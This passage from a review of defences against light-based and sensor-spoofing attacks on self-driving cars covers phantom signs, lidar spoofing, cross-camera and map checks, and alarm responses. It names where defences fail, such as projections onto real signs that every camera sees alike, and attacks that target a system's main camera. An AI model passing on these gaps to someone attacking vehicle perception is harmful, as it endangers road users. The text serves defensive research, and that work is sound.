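The researchers collected images of real signs on night drives and images of phantoms on nine surfaces. They then split the images at random between training and testing, or at least report no separation by location. The result may therefore not hold for new surfaces or for daylight.

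GhostBusters also cannot counter attacks that hide a sign, because it examines only signs that the detector has already found. If a projection makes a real stop sign look like a speed limit, the sign still has a normal position, surface and depth, so the attack would leave little evidence for any check except the light check.

### Agreement across frames and cameras

*Temporal Consistency Checks to Detect LiDAR Spoofing Attacks on Autonomous Vehicle Perception* (You, Hau and Demetriou, 2021) describes software that finds false objects in data from lidar, a sensor that measures distances with laser pulses. The software predicts where objects should be from their earlier movement and compares the prediction with each new detection. This works because a false object that appears for half a second has no history. The software detected more than 98% of attacks and ran 41 times per second.

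The same check against earlier frames could expose a brief phantom in a camera image, but it could also reject a real child who steps out from behind a parked car, because the child would not appear in those frames either. The memory of signs in commercial cars can instead retain a false sign after it disappears.

*AD²* (Sahu, Hazra and colleagues, 2026) proposed a detector that compares three overlapping camera views, and the current frame with the previous one. The detector was trained to recognise three attacks in the CARLA driving simulator: blurring, coloured strips caused by electromagnetic interference, and false objects added digitally. None of these attacks uses light, although the coloured strips resemble laser stripes.

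Checks that compare camera views should work best against light that enters only one camera. A laser aimed at one lens, or a ghost image that a projector creates inside that lens, would not appear in a neighbouring camera's view. A pattern projected onto a stop sign appears in every camera facing the sign and persists from frame to frame, so the views agree even though they are all misleading.

Flicker falls between these cases, because cameras with different exposure times or row delays record different stripes. Guo and colleagues tailor GhostStripe to one camera and expect that it would usually fail against cameras with different specifications. But Apollo's traffic-light software prioritizes its telephoto camera and uses the wide-angle camera as a backup. In such a system, an attacker can concentrate on the main camera.

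### Lidar, radar and other sensors

Lidar and radar can show whether a solid object is present, so a car that required confirmation from either sensor could ignore a pedestrian projected onto the road. The check is less useful for traffic lights and signs, because neither sensor can normally detect a light's colour, and a projection on a real sign doesn't change the sign's shape or distance.

Two cameras can also measure distance, through the small shift of an object between their pictures:

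$$z = \frac{fB}{d}$$

Here $z$ is the distance, $f$ is the focal length in pixels, $B$ is the gap between the cameras and $d$ is the shift in pixels. *Detecting and Identifying Optical Signal Attacks on Autonomous Driving Systems* (2021) uses distances from lidar and from paired cameras to look for attacks. If glare covers an object in one picture, the software can no longer match the object's points correctly between the two pictures, and the calculated distance may disagree with the lidar.

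Extra sensors do not protect a car if its software cannot determine which sensors are reliable. Sahu and colleagues attacked the cameras of two simulated driving systems and left the other sensors untouched. The systems' driving scores, which combine the distance completed with penalties for collisions and traffic violations, still fell by up to 99%. Disturbing only some frames was enough to cause severe failures. Köhler and colleagues likewise warn that it is hard to determine which sensor is under attack.

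Lidar can also be wrong. *MirrorGuard* (November 2026) describes how a mirror can make a nonexistent car appear in lidar data. In 216 real scans with such a phantom, one detector labelled it a car 13 times and another did so 4 times. Neither detector labelled it a car after the study's filter removed suspect points. With the filter, the first detector still found all but 21 of the 3,296 real objects it had found without it. A designer who uses lidar to check the camera may therefore need a second defence to check the lidar.

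Robots can also use their joints, which measure their own positions. *Defending Vision-Language-Action Models against Transferable Attacks via Visual-Proprioceptive Consistency* (2026) describes a defence that compares these measurements with the camera's view of the arm. The researchers tested it on printed patches and on a false second arm, not on light. A spotlight that makes a blue ball look red would probably pass this check, because the arm would still appear in the right place.

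### Maps and changes to signs

A map can be used to detect both false signs and missing ones. With a map, a car could detect a stop sign that a projection had hidden from every camera, which it could not do with lidar. Guo and colleagues suggest detailed digital maps for this purpose but note that these maps are expensive to build and update, may not cover rural areas, and can miss temporary signs.

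*MobilBye* (2019) proposes a cheaper version in which drivers' navigation apps build a shared database of signs. The car would need an internet connection to keep the database current, and an attacker could target the database or falsify the car's satellite position. The study also suggests signs that a car can authenticate, and three-dimensional signs that a flat projection could not imitate. An attacker could still put up a physical copy of a three-dimensional sign or project a pattern onto a real one.

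Maps also cannot supply information that changes from minute to minute, so they show where a traffic light is but not whether it is red. The research car in the Karlsruhe patch tests had a detailed map but still sometimes misread a red light as green.

### What to do after an alarm

Even with an accurate detector, the car must still decide how to respond to an attack. Sahu and colleagues suggest an alarm or a safe halt. This would prevent a laser from making the car drive through a red light, but an attacker could set off the alarm deliberately to block traffic. Slowing down and relying on the map and other sensors would be less disruptive, if these can supply the missing information. They usually cannot supply the colour of a single traffic light, so the car would have to stop or hand control to a person.
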